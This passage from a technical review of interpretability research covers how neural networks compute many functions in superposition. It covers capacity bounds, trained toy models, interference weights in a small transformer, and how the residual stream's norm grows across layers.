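The construction needs four assumptions. The number of active circuits must be far below *D*/*d*. All neurons of an inactive circuit must output zero, and a little noise must not switch them on. The weights of different circuits must be uncorrelated, so that their errors partly cancel.

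### How noise sets the limit

Take one active circuit and one inactive one. Each block has *D*/*d* neurons, so any one copy of the inactive circuit's neuron has a chance of *Sd*/*D* of landing on a neuron that the active circuit uses. With *S* copies, the chance of a collision is about *S*²*d*/*D*. After a collision, the average over the inactive circuit's copies picks up 1/*S* of the active circuit's value. Relative to the signal, the mean square of this leak is therefore

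*S*²*d*/*D* × 1/*S*² = *d*/*D*

With *z* active circuits, the mean square leak is *zd*/*D*. For one active circuit with *D* = 1,000 and *d* = 10, this is 0.01, so a typical leak is a tenth of the signal.

Stored features leak into each other in much the same way. The bigger problem appears one layer later, because the weights of all *T* circuits act on whatever has leaked into them, and an active circuit shares neurons with many of them. The factor *d*/*D* applies again to each one, so the noise that comes back into the active circuit has a mean square of

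*T* × *d*/*D* × *zd*/*D* = *zTd*²/*D*²

This has to stay below 1, the square of the signal, so *T* must be less than *D*²/(*zd*²).

Without suppression, the noise would still multiply by about √(*Td*/*D*) at each layer. For 1,000 circuits in the example, that is a factor of 3.2 per layer, or more than 300 over five layers. The construction prevents this with the flat part of the ReLU. Neurons used only by inactive circuits stay at zero as long as the noise is small, so noise in those circuits does not carry over from one layer to the next. Noise does accumulate in active circuits, but its mean square grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

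All this concerns typical noise. For every circuit to work on every input, even the largest error must be small. The largest of many random draws exceeds their typical size by a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Since there are roughly *T*ᶻ possible combinations of active circuits, this adds a factor of about *z* log *T* to the mean square. The condition becomes

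*z*²*T* log *T* < *D*²/*d*²

This is the main result of Linsefors and Bushnaq: up to logarithmic factors, the network can hold at most *D*²/(*z*²*d*²) circuits.

For *D* = 1,000 and *d* = 10, setting the noise equal to the signal and ignoring constant factors gives these limits:

| Circuits active at once | Limit from typical noise | Limit from worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,400 |
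| 3 | 3,300 | 210 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 30 |

Separate neurons would hold 100 circuits, however many were active. The figure of 10,000, which is (1,000/10)², is an idealised ceiling at which the noise is as strong as the signal. The copying scheme could not reach it, because a block of 100 neurons contains only 4,950 pairs and no two circuits may share a pair. At most 4,950 circuits can therefore have two copies of each neuron, and at most 495 can have five. Reducing the typical noise to a tenth of the signal would lower the ceiling from 10,000 to 100, the same as with separate neurons. Sharing is more useful in wider networks, because its limit grows with the square of *D*/*d*.

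### A test with hand-coded weights

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes a test of this theory in a network with hand-coded weights. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row, when an on/off signal was on. Each circuit had four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two that reset the on/off signal to exactly 0 or 1 if its error was below 0.25. The rotation circuits had some weights in common, which violated the assumption of uncorrelated weights, so the researchers had to embed the average weights separately.

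A network 1,000 neurons wide could hold 250 of these circuits if each had its own neurons, but the researchers put in 557. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four rotations, but all 557 did so only for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed this test at the first rotation. Past a certain point, the errors grew faster than the theory predicted because noise switched on neurons that should have been off, and these let through more noise.

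The theory worked when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below about 0.004. For this network that means fewer than 250 circuits, so sharing neurons gained nothing. If the same threshold applied at a width of 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 of these circuits, ten times as many as with separate neurons. But that is an extrapolation from one kind of circuit. The researchers think extra error-correcting layers could help. Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) gives a construction with no noise for tasks in which exactly one circuit is active on each input.

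### Why weights are scarcer than dimensions

With one active circuit, the ceiling *T* = *D*²/*d*² can be rewritten as *Td*² = *D*². The term *Td*² is the total number of weights that the circuits have between two layers, and *D*² is the number that the large network has. In the example, 10,000 circuits with 100 weights each have a million weights in total, the same number as a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

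Bushnaq and Mendel expect that no cleverer construction will beat this limit, because specifying a circuit takes some minimum number of bits and the network's weights can hold only a limited number. Storing features takes far fewer bits. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that a layer can store about *e*^(*D*/8*zd*)/*d* features of *d* dimensions each. With *z* = 1 and *d* = 10, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 raises that number from about 27,000 to about 7 billion, while the limit on circuits rises only from 10,000 to 40,000.

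Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found a similar contrast within a single layer. They stored *m* on/off features along random directions in one vector, with *k* of them on at a time, and gave every pair of features its own unit to read off whether both were on. They calculated that the width needed for all the units to be right with high probability grows roughly as *k* log *m* when *k* is small compared with *m*. Bringing the *average* number of errors to zero can take twice the width, because units that read the same features tend to fail together. For a million features with ten on at a time, their formula gives about 1,400 dimensions. But a million features make 500 billion pairs, so the layer would need 500 billion readout units, each with its own weights.

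Width becomes the tighter limit when many circuits are active on the same token. A hundred active circuits that need 10 dimensions each would fill a 1,000-dimensional stream, even if the model had learned no others. A transformer's stream also carries results from all the earlier layers, whereas the layers in the 2025 construction don't have to. Bloom's idea of scarcity therefore seems to cover two kinds of competition, one for weights among all the circuits a model learns and one for room in the stream among the circuits active on a given token.

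Comparing weights also assumes that the circuits are independent. *Rotations in Superposition* gives the example of two facts, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris. Both have the same answer, so a model doesn't need a separate lookup circuit for each. All the lookups that end in "Paris" could share one set of neurons, and thousands of apparent circuits may then need only as many weights as a few independent ones.

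### Bounds for logic gates

Bushnaq and Mendel generalised earlier results about simple logic gates. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that compute the AND of every pair of features, when each feature is on or off and only a few are on at once. In their construction, each ReLU neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are on. To check whether two particular features are both on, one averages the neurons that connect to both. Other features can also switch on some of these neurons, but only a small share if few features are on.

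*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the widths that this requires. If the *n* input features are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as √*n*. If each input has its own dimension, the width grows only as the eighth power of log *n*. The second bound is smaller when *n* is large enough, but for a million features the eighth power of the logarithm (to base 2) is about 25 billion, while √*n* is 1,000.

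Errors build up when such layers run one after another, so Hänni and colleagues alternated them with layers that round noisy values back to clean ones. They concluded that a network of width *D* can imitate a logic circuit of width about *D*^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 32,000 signals per layer. The result excludes a small fraction of inputs, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls the argument for it a proof sketch.

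Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the number of weights needed to compute in superposition, mainly by counting weight settings. Suppose an architecture must be able to output the ANDs of *m* given pairs of features in any order, with a different setting of its weights for each order. There are *m*! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(*m*!) bits, or roughly *m* log *m*. For 10,000 outputs that is about 118,000 bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as *m* log *m*. A layer has about as many weights as the square of its width, so with a fixed number of layers the width must grow at least as fast as √(*m* log *m*). The full proof also allows for errors on some inputs.

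Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this bound. When at most two inputs are on at a time, these networks need about √*m* · log *m* neurons and *m* log² *m* parameters. Merely representing *m* features can take as few as log *m* neurons.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any function in a large family, and a single function in that family may need much less width. The network of Hänni and colleagues always computes every pair of features, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound on width for that many pairs is about 700 neurons, while their construction needs about 30. Arbitrary facts, such as which sport each of thousands of people plays, are probably closer to the case that Adler and Shavit studied, while a regular rule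 can take much less capacity.

### Whether training finds such solutions

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) takes these bounds to suggest that an optimally trained MLP of width *d* can compute with up to about *d*² features. But the networks used to establish the bounds were designed rather than trained, and ordinary training might not produce anything like them.

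In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of sparse features. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for each sign, but the trained networks shared neurons between features. In one arrangement, a neuron that served one feature also raised the output for another, and a second neuron lowered that output again.

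Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) then built a larger test, which they called compressed computation. A network with 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, with values between −1 and 1. Ignoring a feature gives an average loss of 1/6 when that feature is active, so a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per feature. The trained network had a loss of about 0.06 per feature and treated all the features alike, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

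Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation, which they had first published as a forum post in June 2025. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream, where they interfered slightly. The target was *x* + ReLU(*x*), and the stream supplied *x* directly, but with a little of the other features mixed in. The neurons therefore had to correct this error as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

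ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* describes how the features mix.

When the researchers set the mixing matrix *M* to zero, the network did no better than one that ignored half the features. A network trained with mixing also returned to that level immediately when they continued its training without mixing. With random mixing matrices, stronger mixing lowered the loss, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. The neurons' weights lay mostly within the 50 directions where *M* was most positive. The low loss therefore came from fitting the mixture, and the network had no advantage on the ReLUs alone. The exact mechanism is still unclear, because weights the researchers derived from *M* alone beat the 0.083 baseline but did not match the trained network.

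Bushnaq suggested in a comment that the task might be the problem. Computation in superposition does many things at low precision, and a squared-error loss on continuous outputs does little to encourage that. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) followed up on this suggestion in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the stream's direct path, which also removed the mixing, and trained on the fourth power of the error. One output that is off by 0.4 adds as much to a squared-error loss as four that are off by 0.2, but it adds four times as much under the fourth power, so training favors spreading the error across outputs.

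With squared error, their network still computed half the features and ignored the rest. When the error was raised to the fourth power instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution. As with stored features, the shape of the loss determines whether the network shares its capacity among all the features or computes some and ignores the rest.

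They also worked out how the network does it. Each feature switches on its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. When they moved the activity produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. A simplified network with the same combinations and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, while computing half the features exactly gave a loss about 28 times as high. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the combinations resemble the random subsets in the designs of Hänni and colleagues. Still, the outputs are imprecise, at about 81% of their proper size, and language models aren't trained on either of these losses.

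Other trained networks have matched the designs less well. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the mechanism that the researchers had designed by hand. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions mostly rely on sparse connections.

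One reason for the difference may be depth. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, noise from inactive circuits first appears in the second layer, so a one-layer network has no such noise to suppress. In preliminary experiments by Linsefors, one-layer networks did not learn to connect each circuit to only a few neurons, but they did when Linsefors added noise to their inputs to imitate the conditions in a later layer.

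It is harder to show that a language model computes in superposition. Hänni and colleagues proved that one can read the ANDs of all pairs of features even from suitable *random* networks, so finding such a signal in a model does not show that the model uses it. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq reports very early results from a more direct approach, which is to split the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into independent parts and count them. Bushnaq rarely found more parts than a layer has neurons, even when counting the simplest possible parts, which read one direction and write one direction. Bushnaq expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any model today comes close to one circuit per weight.

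## What sharing costs: interference between circuits

Linsefors and Bushnaq could calculate the noise in their network because they had chosen its circuits. Nobody has a list of the circuits in a trained language model, so researchers have looked for interference in individual connections between units and asked which connections the model would perform better without.

### Connections that no circuit needs

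Suppose one unit adds the vector *u* to the residual stream, and a later unit responds to the dot product of the stream with *r*. The virtual weight between them, as Elhage and colleagues defined it, is *r*·*u*. The model stores the two vectors rather than this number, and each vector also helps determine its unit's virtual weights with all the other units. Training therefore can't adjust one virtual weight without changing many others.

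In a narrow stream, this produces connections that no circuit needs. For example, the five features arranged as a pentagon share two dimensions. To copy each feature to its own output, a circuit needs five weights of 1 and 20 weights of 0. But each feature also has a weight of cos(72°) = 0.31 to two of the other outputs and cos(144°) = −0.81 to the remaining two. No other choice of vectors would give the required weights, because they form a 5 × 5 matrix with five independent rows, and a product that passes through two dimensions has at most two.

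Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights. Their squares are the interference terms in the formula for *C*ᵢ, which is why each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of only 0.4.

### A toy model with a known circuit

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treated the compression networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* as copying circuits of this kind. Since they knew the right circuit, they could check which virtual weights belonged to it. Their first network had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. That makes 10,000 virtual weights, of which the circuit needs 100. They measured how much removing each virtual weight changed the loss, and this effect predicted whether the weight belonged to the circuit.

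They then trained the same network from a second random start. The wanted weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Josh Batson had seen a similar pattern earlier, when comparing how features affect the predicted tokens in two separately trained language models. That was one of the first hints that real models have interference weights.

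The wanted weights in this first network could be identified by their size, but those in language models can't, so Olah and colleagues built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They trained it to compute ReLU(*Ax* + *v*), where *A* is a matrix with about 200 random connections between features, out of a possible 16,384, and *v* is a constant. After training, many interference weights were as large as the wanted ones, so keeping only the large weights would have kept both kinds.

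Olah and colleagues considered two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight's actual value and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would reach if training could set every virtual weight separately. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, the weight contains −0.2 of interference by the first definition, but by the second it is a real weight, provided that removing it raises the loss. The first definition is awkward because training each virtual weight separately might add connections that the compressed network never represented, and their absence would count as interference. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs.

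Circuits can also share weights without any interference. Suppose two features share one dimension as opposite directions, and each has a circuit that should double it. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding the two circuits' weights, as Linsefors and Bushnaq do in their construction, would give 4, which is wrong for both. Olah and colleagues suspect that a shared weight is sometimes closer to the maximum of the weights the circuits need than to their sum.

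Another of their experiments helps explain why interference weights can grow so large. They trained a network on two groups of 100 features and never activated features from both groups on the same input. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. A connection between two features that never occur together does no damage, so training does not keep it small.

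### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, used the second definition to look for interference in a real, though very small, transformer. It has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and code. Since single neurons often mix several meanings, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added its error back in separately. They then multiplied out all the paths between input tokens, positions in the text, features and output logits. This gave six families of virtual weights:

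| From | To | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logit | 21.0 |
| Feature | Logit | 16.8 |
| Current token or position | Feature | 21.0 |
| Two tokens or positions, as a pair | A head's attention score | 104.9 |
| Token or position that a head attends to | Logit | 83.9 |
| Token or position that a head attends to | Feature | 83.9 |

Together there are about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. Nearly 17 million of those in the first row connect one token to another, and they all come from the embedding and unembedding matrices. The two matrices have only 2.1 million parameters between them and also serve the other paths.

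The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet each of its three paths to the output ranks a different token first: " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" scores fairly high on all three, so it has the highest total when the model adds them up. Within the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

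### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson use two measures to decide what such a weight is doing. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

½ · E[*a*ᵀ*Fa*], with *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to each logit, *p* lists the probability the model gives each token, diag(*p*) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and E is the average over the text. The product *a*ᵀ*Fa* is the variance of the entries of *a* when each token counts in proportion to its probability. It is zero if the weight raises all the logits equally, because that leaves the predictions unchanged. The whole expression approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how much they differ.

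For a weight *w* that affects only the logit of token *j*, the formula becomes

½*w*² · E[*s*²*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)]

where *s* is how active the source is. Take a weight of 1 from a source that is active at strength 1. If the model gives token *j* a probability of 0.5, the weight contributes 0.125 at that point in the text. At a probability of 0.0001 it contributes 0.00005, which is 2,500 times less. The same weight can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether its target is ever a plausible next token when its source is active.

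Helpfulness is the average change in loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the loss rises and negative if the loss falls. For a weight that affects one logit, the change at a given point in the text is

log(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − *e*^(−*sw*)))

plus *sw* if *j* really is the next token. With a weight of 1, a source at strength 1 and a probability of 0.5, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.38 when *j* is not the next token and raises it by 0.62 when it is. The weight is therefore helpful if *j* comes next in more than 38% of such cases. If *j* never comes next, only the logarithm remains, and for a positive weight the logarithm is always negative.

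So the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm, but it does very little because other paths reliably push "utions" down. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". This also suggests why training leaves it in place. Training lowers a wrong token's logit in proportion to the probability the model gives that token, and here the probability is tiny. When Turner, Wu and Batson sort the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" is no longer near the top. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the others near the top are also plausible endings in capitals.

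Large virtual weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the weights to Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

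A third feature, which responds to new lines in computer code, shows how large weights can cancel. Its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from positions in the text. The attention path also carries position information, and the two position inputs nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant input that can't explain when the feature is active. The most effective and helpful weights are mostly negative and come from spaces and other blank tokens. When the surrounding text is code, attention gives new lines and blanks about the same input, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding strongly to the blanks.

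### How much harm the weights do

Turner, Wu and Batson compared the measures across the whole model by estimating the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this pattern if training corrects mistakes in proportion to their effect on the predictions.

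They also removed weights from the model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% of them raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, removing 70% by about 0.01 and removing 85% by 0.07. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32, so removing 85% of the weights costs the model about 1.4% of its improvement over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level.

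A separate random sample of 7,765 weights gives a rough estimate of the total harm. The positive effects in the sample add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the negative ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, so the harm is about 8% of the benefit. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harm would be roughly 0.5 nats per token. This extrapolation is crude, because the effects of removing many weights at once don't simply add up. But the same calculation gives a net benefit of 5.7 nats for all the weights together, and the true figure is 4.9, so the harm estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude.

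The narrow stream may not cause all of this harm. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, after about 98 million tokens, so some of the harmful weights may be mistakes that more training would have corrected. A direct test would be to train the same model with a wider stream and see whether the harm shrinks, but Turner, Wu and Batson studied only one width.

### Why so many weights remain

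Removing interference would still leave a long list of connections, which suggests that interference isn't the main obstacle to reading a model's circuits from its weights. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Most of these do very little. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that 2.43% of all the weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Keeping 99% would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million.

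The figure of 47.6% probably overstates how much the model has learned. A product through a narrow stream creates many small accidental connections, and some of them will help by luck. The helpful weights also only narrowly outnumber the harmful ones, since 12.7% of the sampled weights had no effect and about 40% had negative average helpfulness. The estimates that count each weight by how much it helps are more informative.

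Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the remaining density comes from the choice of units. They doubt that a better score would help much, since even helpfulness, the most direct measure they have, leaves tens of millions of weights. Suppose that 1,000 tokens can end a word and another 1,000 can begin one. If weights connect the tokens directly, the rule that word endings come before word beginnings takes a million of them. If the connections instead pass through a single unit that represents "a word has just ended", the same rule takes only 2,000. All million weights in the first version might be helpful.

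The parameter count supports this explanation. A transformer with 2.9 million parameters can't set 8 million weights independently, let alone 158 million, so many of the helpful weights must follow from shared structure. The experiment doesn't show what the better units would be. Some of the transcoder's features still mix several meanings, so they are one place to look, and the four attention heads probably mix meanings too. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models whose weights are mostly zero, or by splitting the parameters themselves into parts.

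The number of virtual weights a circuit uses is therefore a poor measure of how much capacity it takes up. By that measure, the word-ending rule would seem 500 times larger in one set of units than in the other.

### Cheaper scores for large models

Measuring helpfulness is slow even in this tiny model, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. For larger models, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had already used two scores that need only the virtual weights and a record of which features are active together. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The virtual weight *V* from feature *i* to a later feature *j* is the dot product of *j*'s reading vector with the sum of the vectors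 that *i* writes before *j* reads.

In an 18-layer research model, many large virtual weights connected largely unrelated features. All the connections of 1,000 features were then checked on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because a larger sample of text might have included cases where the connection is used.

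The first score, expected residual attribution (ERA), comes from earlier work on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues. It multiplies the virtual weight by the average activity of the source, counting only tokens where the target is also active:

ERA = *V* · E[*a*ᵢ if *a*ⱼ > 0, otherwise 0]

Ameisen and colleagues introduced the second, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which gives more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activity often mixes several meanings:

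TWERA = *V* · E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ]

Both are zero if the two features are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

But TWERA can also rank a tiny virtual weight highly just because its two features often occur together. And it underrates inhibition. If one feature keeps another from activating, the two are rarely or never active together, so the score is close to zero however important the connection is. The feature for new lines in code depends on this kind of inhibition. Turner, Wu and Batson avoid the problem when they calculate effectiveness for weights into a feature, because they compare the feature's activity with and without the weight. A weight that keeps the feature off therefore still counts.

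Another approach is to look only at features that occur in the same kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 addition problems and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without further filtering. This agrees with the toy model, where some of the largest interference was between groups of features that never occurred together.

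Olah and colleagues compared both kinds of score in their toy networks, along with the size of each weight and how often it was in use. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the total loss reduction each score preserved, rather than how many real weights it found, since the weights a score misses may be unimportant. Because they used the effect on the loss as the standard, this comparison tests whether the easily computed scores can stand in for helpfulness. It doesn't separately test whether they recover the original circuit.

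In the one-layer transformer, Turner, Wu and Batson found that effectiveness and a modified form of expected attribution give quite similar results. They think refining such scores would help little compared with finding better units. Calculating effectiveness for every family of weights in the largest models takes too much compute, so researchers studying those models will still need something like ERA or TWERA.

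### From one layer to many

The weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends are tokens and the path between them goes straight through the residual stream. The results for features are less certain, because the transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP exactly. Turner, Wu and Batson add the transcoder's error to the logits as a correction that isn't part of any virtual weight, so their scores omit whatever part of the MLP's computation the transcoder fails to reproduce.

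This model is simpler than most because it has no layer normalisation. The strength of each virtual weight depends only on how active its source is. With normalisation, it would also depend on everything else in the stream at that position, so a weight could be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

Both measures also depend on the text used to calculate them. A weight between two features that never occur together in ordinary text could still matter if an unusual input activates both. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when asking what a model has learned to do, but they are not fully convinced.

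The largest uncertainty is how depth affects interference. In a one-layer model, an unwanted signal can affect a few features and the predicted token before the computation ends. In a model with dozens of layers, it could disturb many more circuits, although later layers could also learn to cancel it.

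## How room in the residual stream is reused across layers

A signal stays in the residual stream after the last circuit that needs it has read it. If room is short, training should favour models that clear away old signals so that later layers can reuse the same directions. A later component could cancel an old signal by writing its negative. Alternatively, later components could all write more strongly, so that the old signal makes up a shrinking share of what they read. There is evidence for both, and also for signals that avoid interfering with each other by using different directions.

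### Why the stream grows

Bloom was commenting on a post by Heimersheim and Turner about how strongly layers write to the residual stream. They ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and measured the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector at each layer. From about layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by an average of 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold in total. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. The norm grew faster than that in the smallest GPT-2 models, while in some of EleutherAI's models it fell over some of the layers.

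The stream's norm would grow somewhat even without training. If each layer added a vector of the same length in a random direction, the squared length of the stream would rise in proportion to the number of layers. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same linear growth in variance for the usual kind of transformer, which normalises each component's input but not the stream itself. Under this pattern, the norm would grow by about 10% between the fifth layer and the sixth, but by only 1.2% between the fortieth and the forty-first. Steady growth of 4.5% per layer therefore means that later layers write longer and longer vectors.

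Heimersheim and Turner traced most of this growth to the weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention layers' output. For the MLP layers, they fed in random vectors of fixed length, and the outputs grew at the same rate as the real ones from layer 30 to layer 43. The random vectors are an imperfect substitute for real inputs, though, because they produced much larger outputs. It is also less clear how the MLP weights produce the growth, since the individual matrices don't grow at that rate. Part of the explanation seems to be that the share of active neurons rises between layers 5 and 20.

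A commenter on the post suggested that the growth might not serve any special purpose. When a system applies one step after another, small differences in its input often grow or shrink by a similar factor at each step. The same multiplication in the backward pass makes training gradients explode or vanish, and exponential growth in the stream might be the forward-pass version of this effect. Heimersheim replied that vanishing gradients are a problem for transformers that normalise the stream itself after each addition, whereas in GPT-2 XL every layer's output goes straight into the stream and is one unembedding away from the logits. Heimersheim would also have expected a training problem to leave messier weights than such a clean curve implies. The commenter agreed about the gradients but still suspected a connection, and conceded that differences between inputs can grow without the norms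 growing.

*Transformers Get Stable* supports Heimersheim here, since it reports exponential gradients only in the design that normalises the stream. I think the gradient explanation is weaker, but ruling it out doesn't establish what the growth is for.

### Drowning out old signals

Heimersheim and Turner guessed that layer normalisation makes old content easier to drown out than to cancel. To cancel a vector *v*, a component has to write −*v*, and the right length for −*v* depends on the stream's norm. But the component reads only the normalised stream, which shows what share of the stream *v* makes up. If *v* is a tenth of the stream, its length is 10 when the norm is 100 and 40 when the norm is 400, so a component that always writes the same correction would remove too little in one case or too much in the other. Layers can drown out *v* whatever the norm is, by each writing new content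 a few per cent more strongly than the previous layer did.

The norm at the first position in GPT-2 XL's input fits this guess well. It rises steeply in the early layers and falls in the late ones, as it does for padding tokens. The first position always held the same marker and can't attend to any other position, so its activity never varied, and a model could learn the right correction for it during training.

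Part of the growth comes from layers strengthening what is already in the stream. If a layer's output were at right angles to the stream, it would have to be about 30% as long as the stream to produce growth of 4.5%, because 1² + 0.3² is about 1.045². The real outputs were shorter than this, so they must point partly in the same direction as the existing stream.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives another reason for writing more strongly. After *L* independent contributions of length 1, the stream has a norm of about √*L*. To overwrite it, a layer must write a vector of about that length. On this account, the growth in the size of the writes helps layers cancel what is already in the stream as well as drown it out.

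Bloom's argument that the growth must be worth its weight-decay penalty fails if the growth comes from the gains of layer normalisation, which rescale each dimension after normalising and are often exempt from weight decay. Heimersheim and Turner measured the weights with these gains multiplied in, so their results don't show whether the growth comes from weights that training penalises. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces*, the gains are the likely source. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 language models from nine families and found gains that change systematically with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the MLP layers rise almost steadily, and about 99% of dimensions follow the same path. If the growth comes mostly from exempt gains, it incurs little penalty and is only weak evidence that the model benefits from it.

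Srivastava and Kanan interpret the pattern as a code for depth, similar to the codes that mark a token's position in a transformer's input text. However, we would also expect gains to rise with depth if later layers simply had to write more strongly.

### How far back a layer can read

Turner calculated how growth in the residual stream's norm would affect an early signal. In the example, the stream has norm 100 at layer 0, and the MLP there adds an output of norm 5. If the stream's norm grows by 5% per layer, after 30 layers it is 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432. The early output has then gone from 5% of the stream's norm to about 1.2%, so it should have much less effect on what layer 30 computes.

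This led Turner to define an effective layer horizon. It is the smallest *k* for which replacing the stream at each layer with the sum of what the last *k* layers wrote leaves the model's outputs or abilities qualitatively the same. A short horizon would rule out direct connections between distant layers, as Turner had hoped. It would also mean that the model computes through long chains of layers, since no circuit could skip from the input to the end.

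Joseph Miller tested the idea on GPT-2 XL by letting each layer read the outputs of only a fixed number of preceding layers, called the horizon. With the shortest horizons, the loss was close to 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell most steeply as the horizon grew from 10 to 25 layers, then approached that of the intact model. Miller judged GPT-2 small too small to have a horizon of its own.

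Turner points out a confounder in the experiment, which is that lengthening the horizon also reduces the number of restricted layers. A horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers, because none of them reads outputs from further back than that. About 38 of the 48 layers are restricted at a horizon of 10, but only about 23 at a horizon of 25. The loss would therefore fall as the horizon lengthens even if layers used near and distant outputs equally. Turner suggests restricting only layers 20 and above while testing horizons of up to 20, which would leave the lower layers unstudied. The errors presumably also compound, since a layer that reads a shortened stream writes a changed output for the next layers to read.

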